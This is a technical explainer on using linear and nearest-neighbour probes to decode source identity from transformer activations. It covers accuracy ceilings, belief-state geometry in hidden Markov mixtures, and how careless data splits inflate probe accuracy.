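# Linear and nearest-neighbour probes for source identity in transformer activations

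## What the linear probe and the nearest-neighbour probe measure

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network, to find out what information that activity holds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the linear probe, the most common kind, to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. A less common kind, the nearest-neighbour probe, stores labelled examples and gives each new example the most common label among the stored ones closest to it. The two probes can give different results on the same data, and those differences help show how the network arranges its activity.

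The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other discrete symbols) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer $\ell$ adds its output to that vector:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

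Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. An activation is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers.

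### Two generators and one model

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers on a toy version of the problem. Two generators produce the training text, each with probability one half, and whichever one starts a sequence also finishes it. Both emit the same filler words. One of them occasionally emits "Mr. Dursley", the other "Mr. Wonka". The source identity of a sequence is the label that names its generator, and the model never sees that label. It sees only a mixture,

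$$Q(x_{1:\ell}) = \sum_j Q(j)\,Q^{(j)}(x_{1:\ell}),$$

where $Q^{(j)}$ is the distribution of source $j$. The best next-token prediction under this mixture averages the predictions of the separate sources, weighting each by its source posterior, the probability of that source given the tokens so far. Until a name appears the posterior is even, and after the first "Mr." the model can do no better than split its bet. One name settles the matter, and the trained models did predict later names with high confidence.

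The same paper also has a case where the source becomes clear more slowly, in which each sequence records the flips of one of two biased coins. Suppose coin A lands heads with probability 0.7 and coin B with probability 0.3, and both are equally likely at the start. Three heads in a row multiply the odds on A by $(7/3)^3 \approx 12.7$, so the posterior for A is about 0.93 and the probability of heads on the next flip is about 0.67. A model that predicts 0.5 instead has a higher training loss on average.

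This pressure acts on the outputs, though. In the Wonka text, a transformer could attend back to the earlier name whenever a new "Mr." appears, and carry nothing about the source through the filler in between. Whether a given activation holds the source therefore has to be tested, in real text as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes logistic regressions, one per layer, on the residual stream at the last position of a prompt, to test whether information about authorship is available there.

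### The two probes

The linear probe here is softmax regression. It gives each source $j$ a weight vector $w_j$ and a bias $b_j$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_j \cdot x + b_j)}{\sum_i \exp(w_i \cdot x + b_i)}$$

The linear probe predicts the source with the highest score. Two sources $i$ and $j$ tie on the hyperplane $(w_i - w_j)\cdot x + b_i - b_j = 0$, so each source gets a single region with flat sides. The probe works only if such boundaries can separate the sources. A boundary may have any orientation and may pass through a region dense with points.

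The k-NN probe has no weights to fit. It finds the $k$ training activations closest to $x$, written $N_k(x)$, and returns their commonest label:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_j \; \#\{\, i \in N_k(x) : y_i = j \,\}$$

Distance is Euclidean unless stated otherwise. *LeJEPA* (2025) averages the labels of all training points within a fixed radius, so $k$ varies from place to place. *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (2024) reports the average fraction of neighbours that share a point's class instead of taking a vote. All of these methods assume that nearby points share a label. The boundaries between classes can be curved or fragmented to any degree, provided the training points are dense enough to trace them.

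Transforming the activations can change which ones are nearest to each other. Suppose every activation $x$ becomes $Ax + t$, with $A$ an invertible matrix. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives identical scores if its weights are changed to $A^{-\top}w$ and its bias is adjusted. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work through this case in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* and list which transformations leave common measurements unchanged. For agreement between nearest neighbours, these are only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling.

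An illustration: one coordinate is −1 for source A and +1 for source B, and fifty other coordinates hold unrelated noise with a spread of 0.1. Both probes do well. Stretch the fifty noise coordinates a thousandfold and the linear boundary is still there, while the k-NN probe now picks its neighbours almost entirely by noise and falls towards chance. (A fitted linear probe is a little less immune than the algebra suggests, since the usual penalty on large weights depends on scale, as Yao and colleagues also point out.)

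### The probe gap

The probe gap is the difference between the two accuracies on held-out activations:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{k\text{-NN}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{linear}}$$

The gap is positive when the k-NN probe does better, which can happen when one source occupies several separate patches of the space. It is negative when the linear probe does better, which can happen when variation unrelated to the source dominates the distances.

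The gap between the k-NN and linear probes differs from the gap that probing papers more often report. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026), for instance, compares a linear probe with a small MLP probe on the same embeddings and takes the difference as a measure of non-linear encoding. A well-fitted MLP can imitate a linear probe, so it should rarely do much worse. The k-NN and linear probes have no such ranking, since each can succeed where the other fails. The gap between them depends on both the shape of the boundaries and the scale of everything else in the activation, so it does not measure the amount of non-linearity.

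The gap between the two probes' accuracies also doesn't show how high those accuracies are. It is zero whether both probes score 95% or both score 52%, so a report of the gap should include both accuracies and the accuracy ceiling, which is the best score that the tokens themselves allow.

### Three meanings of "linearly encoded"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the phrase "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) find it used for a theoretical premise, an empirical finding and a methodological convenience. They argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset. For source identity, three meanings need to be kept apart.

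One meaning of "linearly decodable" is that a linear probe can predict the class. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses the phrase this way, training a separate softmax probe for each depth and training checkpoint to predict the hidden variables that generated the sentences. In this report, a source counts as linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on held-out data with close to ceiling accuracy. The choice of label matters a good deal, because the same information can be linearly decodable under one label but not another. Lee and colleagues describe a transformer trained on Othello games, where linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75%, and later probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

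A stronger meaning is that linear regression recovers a probability. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) uses training data from a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states as it emits tokens. The paper labels each activation with the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states (the belief state), then fits a linear map from activations to probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) applies the same method to off-the-shelf language models. It fits the map on 1,000 token positions, tests it on 4,000, and compares the fit with controls such as shuffled belief states.

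If the source posterior is an exact linear function of the activation, then a linear classifier can reach the accuracy ceiling by picking the source with the largest posterior. But reaching the ceiling does not show that the posterior is linear in the activation, because an activation that stored only the more likely source would allow the same accuracy without distinguishing 55% confidence from 99%.

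Another, subtler mismatch is that softmax regression makes the *log-odds* linear in $x$, whereas least squares makes the *probability* linear. If the activation in the two-coin example stored the number of heads minus the number of tails, differences of 0, 3 and 6 would give posteriors for coin A of 0.50, 0.93 and 0.994. Each step adds the same amount to the log-odds, so a softmax probe can match the posterior exactly. A least-squares probe can't, because the three probabilities don't lie on a straight line.

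Another problem with the coins is that the correct forecast for heads is $0.3 + 0.4p$, where $p$ is the posterior for coin A, so a regression that recovers $p$ may be picking up only the model's next-token prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* has the same problem with one of its 40 hidden Markov models, whose belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe can tell them apart.

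The remaining, causal meaning is that adding a direction $v$ to the activation, $x' = x + \alpha v$, changes the model's behaviour. Steering vectors rely on this, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the expectation behind them, that a feature with its own direction can be used to control behaviour. A successful probe does not guarantee this, because later layers may not use the direction that the probe finds.

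Under the change of coordinates above, a probe's weights become $A^{-\top}w$ but a displacement becomes $Av$, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the two are interchangeable only once someone has fixed a geometry for the space. Although the residual stream is additive, every later layer recomputes its own contribution non-linearly from the altered vector, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, so the effect of adding $v$ has to be measured.

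All three meanings can hold at once. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained six-layer transformers on sequences from three sources, which were biased dice in one experiment and Markov chains (where each token depends only on the one before) in another. In the middle layers the activation at position $t$ came close to

$$x_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_j \beta_{t,j}\,\theta_j + \nu_{s_t},$$

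a mean for the position, a weighted blend of one vector $\theta_j$ per source, and a vector for the current token $s_t$. The weights $\beta_{t,j}$ closely tracked the source posterior. Under this additive structure, linear probes recover the same source vectors as simple averages do.

Yan and colleagues then overwrote the weights with random ones and checked whether the outputs changed to match. The divergence between the model's predictions and those implied by the new weights fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. Even in this simple setting, the blend fits much worse in the last two layers of the Markov model, with an $R^2$ of 0.60 and 0.52.

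### Linear decodability and clusters

A categorical encoding is one in which activations form separate groups by source, so activations from the same source are closer together than activations from different sources. An encoding can be both categorical and linear, so we can't use the gap between the two probes to decide between them, as a few lines of algebra show.

Give each source $j$ a centroid $c_j$, the mean of its activations, and assign a new point $x$ to the nearest one. The squared distance is

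$$\|x - c_j\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2c_j \cdot x + \|c_j\|^2.$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every source and drops out of the comparison. Minimising the distance therefore means maximising

$$2c_j \cdot x - \|c_j\|^2,$$

which is linear in $x$. It is a softmax probe with $w_j = 2c_j$ and $b_j = -\|c_j\|^2$. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, make this observation about an image classifier that works by nearest class mean.

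If every activation lies within a radius $r$ of its own source's centroid, and the centroids lie more than $2r$ apart, a linear probe with perfect accuracy exists. This is true however the clusters are arranged, even if three centroids lie on a line. For centroids at 0, 1 and 2, the probe can use the scores $0$, $2x - 1$ and $4x - 4$. At $x = 1$, the middle source scores 1 and the other two score 0. A single yes-or-no linear classifier could not separate the middle source from the other two, which is one reason to use softmax. The guarantee no longer holds if a source has two clusters with another source between them.

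A successful linear probe shows that the classes are linearly separable, but not that they form clusters. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) write in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* that successful probing implies both. However, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which compares linear probes with density-based clustering on image models, notes that a linear probe can divide the data even where their density is uniform, because it uses the labels.

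If ten thousand points are spread evenly over a square, with the left half from source A and the right half from source B, they form no clusters. A linear probe still classifies nearly all of them correctly, and a k-NN probe misses only a few along the dividing line. A categorical encoding would also produce high accuracy from both probes, so that result is not enough to distinguish it from an even spread like this one.

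In the table, "high" means close to the accuracy ceiling and "low" means well short of it.

| Linear probe | k-NN probe | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Flat boundaries separate the sources and neighbours mostly share one; separate clusters are possible but unproven. |
| High | Low | Flat boundaries separate the sources, but distance mostly follows something else. |
| Low | High | Neighbours share a source, but the linear probe found no flat boundaries that separate the sources. |
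| Low | Low | Neither probe recovers the source from these activations, though another kind of classifier might. |

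## Defining the source label and the best accuracy any probe can reach

Both probes predict a source label, and their scores are hard to interpret without knowing how accurately the best possible classifier could predict that label from the tokens. A score of 70% may be close to that limit or far below it. When the data come from synthetic generators, an experimenter can calculate the limit exactly.

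### Choosing the label

The label is the generator that produced the sequence, which the experimenter knows from the code that made the data. Every position in a sequence has the same label, even the first few, where the tokens give little evidence about which generator produced them.

Another option is to label each activation with the most probable source given the tokens so far. This label differs from the true source whenever a sequence looks more like another generator's work. The tokens fully determine the label, so a probe could in principle predict it every time, and the accuracy ceilings below do not apply. The probe's accuracy would show how well the activation reproduces an ideal observer's guess.

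The label should also be something that the model has to infer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences of numbers in which each term is a weighted sum of the two before it, modulo 127, and the rule is the pair of weights. In one version, a single unnamed rule governs the whole sequence. In the other, the rule can change at every step, and a tag in the input identifies the current one. A probe for the rule could succeed on the tagged version just by detecting the tag. The untagged version is also much harder to learn. The two-layer baseline model learned a mixture of ten rules with tags, but only two without them.

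Chen and colleagues' untagged task also shows how much the best possible score depends on position. Suppose there are two equally common rules and the starting values are random. The first two numbers are only starting values, so a guess about the rule is right half the time. The third number is the first one that the rule produces. Two different rules $a$ and $b$ give the same third number only if

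$$(a_1 - b_1)\,q_2 + (a_2 - b_2)\,q_1 \equiv 0 \pmod{127},$$

which happens for one pair of starting values in 127. The best possible accuracy therefore jumps from 50% to about 99.6% with a single token.

### Why the tokens limit every probe

In a transformer that reads from left to right, the activation at position $t$ is a fixed function of the tokens $x_{1:t}$. The same tokens always give the same vector (as long as any random dropout is off). A probe is in turn a function of the activation, so its guess is a function of the tokens too. Call that guess $g(x_{1:t})$. The probability that it is right is the posterior of the source it names, and no source has a higher posterior than the most probable one:

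$$P(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(g(x_{1:t}) \mid x_{1:t})\,\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j\, p(j \mid x_{1:t})\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy ceiling. The argument doesn't depend on the type of probe, so the same ceiling applies to a linear probe, a k-NN probe and a large neural network. It also applies at every layer, because later layers can make the source easier to read but cannot add evidence that the tokens lack.

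The posterior in this formula must use the true generators and the source proportions in the test set. If the model trained on nine sequences from source A for every one from source B, but the test set has equal numbers of each, the ceiling uses equal priors. With synthetic sources, the experimenter computes the posterior for each test sequence and averages the largest entries. For real text, nobody has the exact generators, so the ceiling is unknown. The average accuracy of any classifier that reads the text directly is a lower bound, because it can't exceed the ceiling.

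The limit holds on average, so a probe can beat it by luck on a finite test set. With 2,000 independent test sequences and a ceiling of 84.6%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. An accuracy several standard errors above the ceiling suggests that information about the labels has leaked into the test.

### The ceiling for two coins

Take two equally likely coins, A with heads probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds on A by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ and each tail divides them by 1.5, so after $h$ heads and $t$ tails

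$$\frac{p(A \mid x)}{p(B \mid x)} = 1.5^{\,h-t}.$$

The ideal observer names A if heads are ahead and B if tails are ahead. By symmetry, the accuracy after an odd number $n$ of tosses is the probability that coin A gives more heads than tails:

$$C(n) = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.6^{\,i}\, 0.4^{\,n-i}.$$

The ceiling is 60% after one toss. After five, it is 68.3%, the sum of the probabilities of three, four and five heads (0.3456, 0.2592 and 0.0778). It reaches 84.6% after 25 tosses and 97.8% after 100. An even-numbered toss never raises the ceiling. For example, the second toss either agrees with the first, which leaves the guess unchanged, or cancels it, which leaves a tie.

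After 25 tosses, about 15% of sequences contain more evidence for the wrong coin than for the right one. Even a perfect probe gets these wrong, whatever the model, so its accuracy is about 85%. A probe that scores 84% after 25 tosses has therefore extracted almost all the available information about the source, but one with the same score after 100 tosses is missing a lot.

Pooling positions also changes the ceiling. If the test set takes one activation from each of the first 25 tosses of every sequence, the ceiling is the average of $C(n)$ over those positions, or 75.1%. Comparing pooled accuracy with the 84.6% ceiling for the last toss would make a probe that reaches the pooled ceiling look nearly ten points short.

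### Sources with hidden states

Coin flips are independent, so the counts of heads and tails contain all the evidence about which coin produced them. In most interesting sources, each output depends on earlier ones, so an observer has to track both which source is running and what state it is in.

Let each source $k$ be a hidden Markov model with one matrix $T_k^{(x)}$ per token $x$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $x$. Write $w_k$ for the posterior of source $k$, and $\eta_k$ for the observer's belief about the states of source $k$ on the assumption that $k$ is the one running. The belief $\eta_k$ is a row of probabilities that add up to one. The full belief is a list of blocks, one for each source:

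$$b = (w_1\eta_1,\; w_2\eta_2,\; \dots,\; w_K\eta_K).$$

When token $x$ arrives, the observer multiplies each block by its own source's matrix. The blocks don't mix, because a sequence never moves from one source to another. The new block $w_k\eta_k T_k^{(x)}$ adds up to $w_k P_k(x)$, where $P_k(x)$ is the probability that source $k$ gave to this token. The observer then divides every block by the total, so that all the entries add up to one again:

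$$w_k' = \frac{w_k P_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j P_j(x)}, \qquad \eta_k' = \frac{\eta_k T_k^{(x)}}{P_k(x)}.$$

The left-hand equation applies Bayes' rule to the sources, and the right-hand one is the usual update within a source. The product $w_k'\eta_k'$ is the new block, so the list keeps the same form after every token.

In an example with two sources of two states each, both sources start at weight 0.5, and the next token has probability 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second. After that token, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If the updated beliefs about the states are (0.9, 0.1) for the first source and (0.5, 0.5) for the second, multiplying them by the source weights gives the full list (0.675, 0.075, 0.125, 0.125). The first two entries add up to 0.75 and the last two to 0.25, which are the source weights.

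This works in general. Since $\eta_k$ adds up to one, summing block $k$ gives $w_k$, and a sum is a linear operation. Suppose a linear map recovers the belief vector from the activation $a$, so that $b = Wa + c$. Adding up the rows of $W$ and the entries of $c$ that belong to block $k$ gives

$$w_k = \Big(\sum_{i \in k} W_i\Big)\cdot a + \sum_{i \in k} c_i.$$

A linear probe with these weights scores each source by its exact posterior probability and achieves the best accuracy any probe can reach. Whether trained transformers represent the belief vector linearly remains to be shown.

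### The experiment with two hidden Markov models

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), of the research group Simplex, tested this in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*. "Nonergodic" describes data from several sources where each sequence comes from only one. Their sources were two versions of Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three possible tokens. The versions use the same tokens but have different transition probabilities, so no single token reveals the source, which must be inferred from how tokens follow one another. Each training sequence was a start marker followed by 127 tokens from one version, and the two versions were equally common.

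For this mixture, the theory predicts a full belief with six entries that add up to one, so it varies in five dimensions. The three entries for each source lie in a triangle scaled by that source's posterior probability, so as one source becomes more likely, its triangle grows and the other shrinks. Plotted over many contexts, the entries for one source fill a cone, with contexts where the source is almost certain at the wide end and contexts that rule it out at the tip. Within each triangle, the reachable beliefs of Mess3 form a fractal.

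Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on next-token prediction alone, then fitted a linear map from the residual stream after the third layer to the exact belief vectors. On held-out contexts the map reached an $R^2$ of about 0.985, and plots of its output showed the two cones. They found the belief representation in every layer after the first, and the regression error fell during training as the model's loss approached the optimum. The geometry was clearest when they initialized the network with small weights.

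The same regression on an untrained network gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) explains that a random layer computes random features of the preceding tokens, so a probe can recover part of any variable that depends on them. In the Mess3 mixture, the most recent token alone gives some information about the current state. The trained score should therefore be compared with 0.45, and training accounted for about 97% of the variance that the untrained network left unexplained.

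This experiment also avoids a problem with the coins, where the source posterior and the next-token forecast are linearly equivalent. Here the forecast covers three tokens and varies in only two dimensions, while the belief varies in five. Many contexts lead to the same forecast but different beliefs, so a model that stored only its next-token prediction could not produce the full geometry.

However, a high $R^2$ for the whole belief vector doesn't guarantee that a probe can identify the source accurately. Suppose that only 5% of the total variance in the beliefs comes from the balance between the two sources, and the rest from the states within them. A total $R^2$ of 0.985 leaves 1.5% of the variance unexplained, and if all of that fell on the balance between the sources, the map would miss 30% of the variation that matters for a source probe. The visible cones make this case unlikely, but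 a direct test would fit a source classifier and compare its accuracy with the ceiling at each position.

Ray and colleagues regressed on beliefs and did not fit a k-NN probe, so they did not measure the probe gap. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that reports both a linear and a k-NN probe on mixtures of this kind. The closest work uses linear probes, as Chen and colleagues do for their recurrence rules.

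The theory also does not predict the gap between the linear and k-NN probes. If activations contained only the belief vector, nearby activations would have similar posteriors, and with enough data a k-NN vote would approach the same maximum accuracy as the linear probe. But activations also carry information about the current token and its position, and the derivation does not determine how much this information adds to the distances between them.

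Ray and colleagues note that their layout of the beliefs follows from assuming that the representation updates linearly, apart from normalisation, and that a linear readout gives the token probabilities. If these assumptions are relaxed a little, a network could instead store each $\eta_k$ at full size and keep the weights $w_k$ separately. This alternative takes the same number of dimensions and contains the same information.

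A linear source probe would work on either layout, since $w_k$ is a linear function of both. Distances between contexts would differ, because beliefs about the states of a nearly excluded source shrink almost to zero in the block layout but keep their full size in the separate layout. In the separate layout, two contexts that both clearly come from source A can therefore be far apart just because they imply different states for source B.

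Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, show that training can favour one layout over another when either would work. They built sequences from five parallel processes, merging the five outputs into a single token at each step. A joint representation of all the hidden states needs 242 dimensions, while separate representations need only 10 in total, with no loss of information. The trained models used about 10. Unlike alternative sources, the five processes are all always running, so the result does not settle which layout training would produce for source identity.

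A transformer may also represent the belief across several layers, with no single layer containing all of it. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, one of the training processes has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token forecast. The regression failed on the final residual stream but succeeded on the concatenated activations of all layers. The same could happen with two sources that give the same next-token forecast in some context but diverge later. A single-layer probe would then fall short of the ceiling, even though the information is present in the network as a whole.

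### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

Mess3 sequences are very different from natural language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) tried a more realistic case, using Gemma-2-2B to generate ordinary text while adding a signal to its residual stream. The signals were eight unrelated features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jerpelea added one of the eight at each token, and the added feature is the hidden state. It stays the same with probability 0.95 at each step and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours on a ring, so it lasts about 20 tokens on average.

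This is a changing label, unlike a source that stays fixed for the whole sequence. The ideal observer can still track it. It knows the ring and the writer's token probabilities under each feature, and updates its belief $b_t$ by

$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}\, P_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

To make this calculation exact, Jerpelea rebuilt the writer's cached context at every token, so that earlier nudges could affect later tokens only through the visible text. The observer named the current state correctly 76.2% of the time, which is the best accuracy any probe can reach.

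Each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Identifying one of eight equally likely states takes about 2.1 nats, but a typical stay of 20 tokens provides only one or two, so the state often changes before there is enough evidence to identify it. If one feature had stayed active throughout each 256-token document, the evidence would have kept adding up and the best possible accuracy at late positions would have been much higher.

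A 110-million-parameter transformer was then trained from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text, with no access to the labels or to the writer. Jerpelea fitted a linear regression from the transformer's activations to the observer's beliefs and took the state with the highest predicted probability as the guess. The best layer reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 and an accuracy of 0.577. Random guessing among the eight states would give an accuracy of 0.125, and the ceiling is 0.762.

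Two comparison models help explain the 0.577. The first was trained on text from the same writer without any nudging. Its $R^2$ was low but still beat chance, presumably because the eight features also occur in ordinary language. The second was trained on text with the same eight features and the same average stay in each state, but with jumps to any of the other seven states instead of only the two neighbours. On the original text it reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 0.52. Most of the main model's accuracy therefore comes from recognising the features, and only a small part from knowing the order in which they change. When Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first change, where the order is no help, the main model and the second comparison model had indistinguishable scores.

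The shortfall of almost 19 points has several possible causes. The observer uses the exact shifts in the writer's token probabilities under each feature, while a much smaller model has to estimate them from limited text. Some of the evidence may never enter the activations. Some may be there in a form that a linear map can't extract, or be spread across layers. Comparing a linear probe with a k-NN probe on these activations could help separate the last two explanations from the first, but the study reports only linear readouts.

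Changing labels also distort averages. Jerpelea computed the mean activation for each of the eight states and found them arranged in the order of the ring. But just after a change, the activation still reflects the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this lag alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A weaker ring remained in another plane, which explained 38% of the variance among the averages, and the true order fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders. The same lag would affect a k-NN probe, since activations just after a change may lie among those of the old state.

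The accuracy ceiling also assumes an observer who knows that the label changes, which a model may not have learned. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sources that never change, each built from two independent Markov chains. In a test, they replaced the transition matrices of both chains after 256 tokens. The ideal predictor for the training data keeps counting evidence from before the change, and its calculated extra loss was 0.345 bits by token 1,024. The transformer's was 0.350 bits. Such a model will perform poorly compared with an observer who expects changes, even though it does almost exactly what is optimal for its training data.

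### When a model needs the source at all

Feder and Urbanke also trained two models on coin tosses, one with a heads probability that was always 0.2 or 0.8, and the other with a probability that could be anything between 0 and 1. With two possible coins, a good forecast weights them by their posterior probabilities. With a continuous range, there is no list of sources to choose from, and the best forecast of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Both models closely followed the ideal predictor for their own training data. On sequences with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for the model trained on two coins than for the other model, and the ideal predictors differed by 2.290 bits. The difference is less than a hundredth of a bit per prediction, so the training pressure to learn which sources exist can be quite small.

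Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied what happens as the number of sources grows. They drew $K$ random Markov chains over ten symbols and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from them. A model can predict the next symbol in two main ways. It can work out which chain is running and use the stored transition probabilities $T^{(k)}$ for the current symbol $\mu$:

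$$\hat p(\tau \mid \mu) = \sum_k w_k\, T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu}.$$

Or it can ignore the list of chains and count what has followed $\mu$ so far in this sequence:

$$\hat p(\tau \mid \mu) = \frac{m_{\tau\mu} + 1}{n_\mu + 10},$$

where $n_\mu$ is the number of earlier times that $\mu$ has had a successor and $m_{\tau\mu}$ is how often that successor was $\tau$. The source does not appear in this formula. Identifying the chain gives good predictions from fewer tokens, but the network has to store all $K$ transition matrices in its weights.

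With fewer than about 94 chains, the models learned to identify the chain. Above that number they learned to count instead, and some began identifying chains only after much more training. From about 256 chains, the models memorised only some of them. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above around 7,000 chains, models never switch from counting to identifying chains, however long they are trained. The accuracy ceiling does not depend on which method a model learned. A long sequence may identify one chain out of 10,000 almost perfectly, so the ceiling can be near 100% even for a model that does not use the label.

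Linear decodability can mislead in the other direction as well. For equally likely chains, and leaving out a small term for the first symbol, the log-posterior is

$$\log w_k = \sum_{\mu,\tau} m_{\tau\mu} \log T^{(k)}_{\tau\mu} + \text{a term that is the same for all } k.$$

This is linear in the transition counts, so if a model stored all 100 counts at one position, a softmax probe could predict the source with the best possible accuracy even though the model had never represented the source itself.

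Gibson and colleagues dealt with this by training separate linear decoders to predict the chain and the transition statistics from the second attention layer's output vector, in models that had learned to identify chains. For comparison, they trained reference vectors to encode each quantity and measured how well vectors trained for one could be used to decode the other. The models' vectors carried more information about the chain than the reference vectors for the statistics did, as long as $K$ was small enough for the model's width, but they never carried more about the statistics than the reference vectors for the chain did. Gibson and colleagues conclude that the models represent the posterior over chains.

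In a model trained on 128 chains, they also replaced this vector in one sequence with the vector from a sequence generated by another chain. The model then predicted with the other chain's transition probabilities, which shows that its output depends on the information in that vector. In two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which are designed to keep near neighbours close together, the vectors formed separate clusters by chain as training went on. The study therefore has a linear decoder and t-SNE maps for the same vectors, but no k-NN accuracy to compare with a linear one.

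The number of sources only partly determines which strategy a model learns. Gibson and colleagues found that the two strategies compete during training, and whichever improves first tends to suppress the other. Slowing down the counting circuit roughly doubled the threshold of 94 chains, and giving the model the true chain as an extra input raised it about tenfold. They also trained 64 models at the threshold, using the same set of chains but different random starts. Some soon learned to count, while others still had not after 50,000 training steps.

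## Splitting the activations and computing the gap

A careless split of the data can change either probe's accuracy by more than the gap between them. Most of the trouble goes away if the work follows this order:

1. Choose the layer and token position to probe, or a rule for choosing them that never looks at the test data.
2. Collect equal numbers of sequences from each source.
3. Divide the sequences into folds (parts of the data that each serve once as the test set), keeping every sequence whole.
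4. For each test fold, fit and tune both probes on the other folds.
5. Score both probes on the same held-out activations and record which probe got each one right.

The simplest design takes one activation per sequence. Di Cicco (2026) used it in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* to test whether a model's activations predict if the code it is about to write will work. Each of the 444 programming tasks had one activation per layer, taken at the last token of the prompt, so no task could appear on both sides of a split.

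With equal numbers of sequences from each of $K$ sources, chance accuracy is $1/K$ for both probes. If 90% of the sequences came from one source, a probe could score 90% by always naming it, and k-NN votes would lean towards it because it supplies most of the neighbours. The experimenter can balance synthetic generators by generating more text, but found text is harder to balance. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) used 12,823 Reddit comments labelled neutral and only 39 labelled grief, and reported a score that gives every label equal weight. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) similarly averages the accuracy of each class for two classes of 42 and 58 examples, which keeps chance at 50%.

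The folds should also have similar label proportions. *Gate AI* (2026), a security evaluation for language models, first estimated leakage with folds that kept related rows together but ignored their labels. This confounded leakage with the effect of uneven label proportions. The revised version uses stratified group folds, which still keep related rows together but also hold the label proportions roughly constant.

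### Why random splits favour the k-NN probe

A sequence of 127 tokens has 127 activations at each layer. If the experimenter uses all of them and splits them at random, most held-out activations will have others from the same sequence in the training set. Activations from the same sequence have the same source label, and they tend to lie close together because they share much of their context. The k-NN probe can therefore classify held-out activations correctly by matching them to others from the same sequence, without detecting anything about the source.

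Suppose a dataset has 5,000 sequences with 20 activations each, in 768 dimensions. Each sequence forms a tight cluster at a random location unrelated to its source, and the two sources are equally common. After a random 80/20 split, a held-out activation has about 15 others from its own sequence in the training set. With $k=5$, all its neighbours come from that sequence, so the k-NN probe scores close to 100%. The linear probe has too few weights to memorise 5,000 arbitrary labels, but it can fit some of them, and a least-squares version would score about 66%. The gap is 34 points, even though the activations contain no information about the source. Splitting by sequence brings both probes down to 50%.

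Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured a similar effect on 2,047 tabular datasets by copying test rows into the training data. With 10% duplication, the average rise in AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking), divided by the standard deviation of the rise across datasets, was 1.01 for k-NN and 0.44 for logistic regression. With 30% duplication, it was 1.25 and 0.48. Roth did not test neural activations, but the mechanism is the same, since a copied test row's nearest neighbour is its copy in the training data.

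However, a linear probe can exploit leakage just as well when there are few sequences and many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of $d+1$ points in general position, so with 500 sequences and 768 dimensions the linear probe can memorise every cluster in the illustration.

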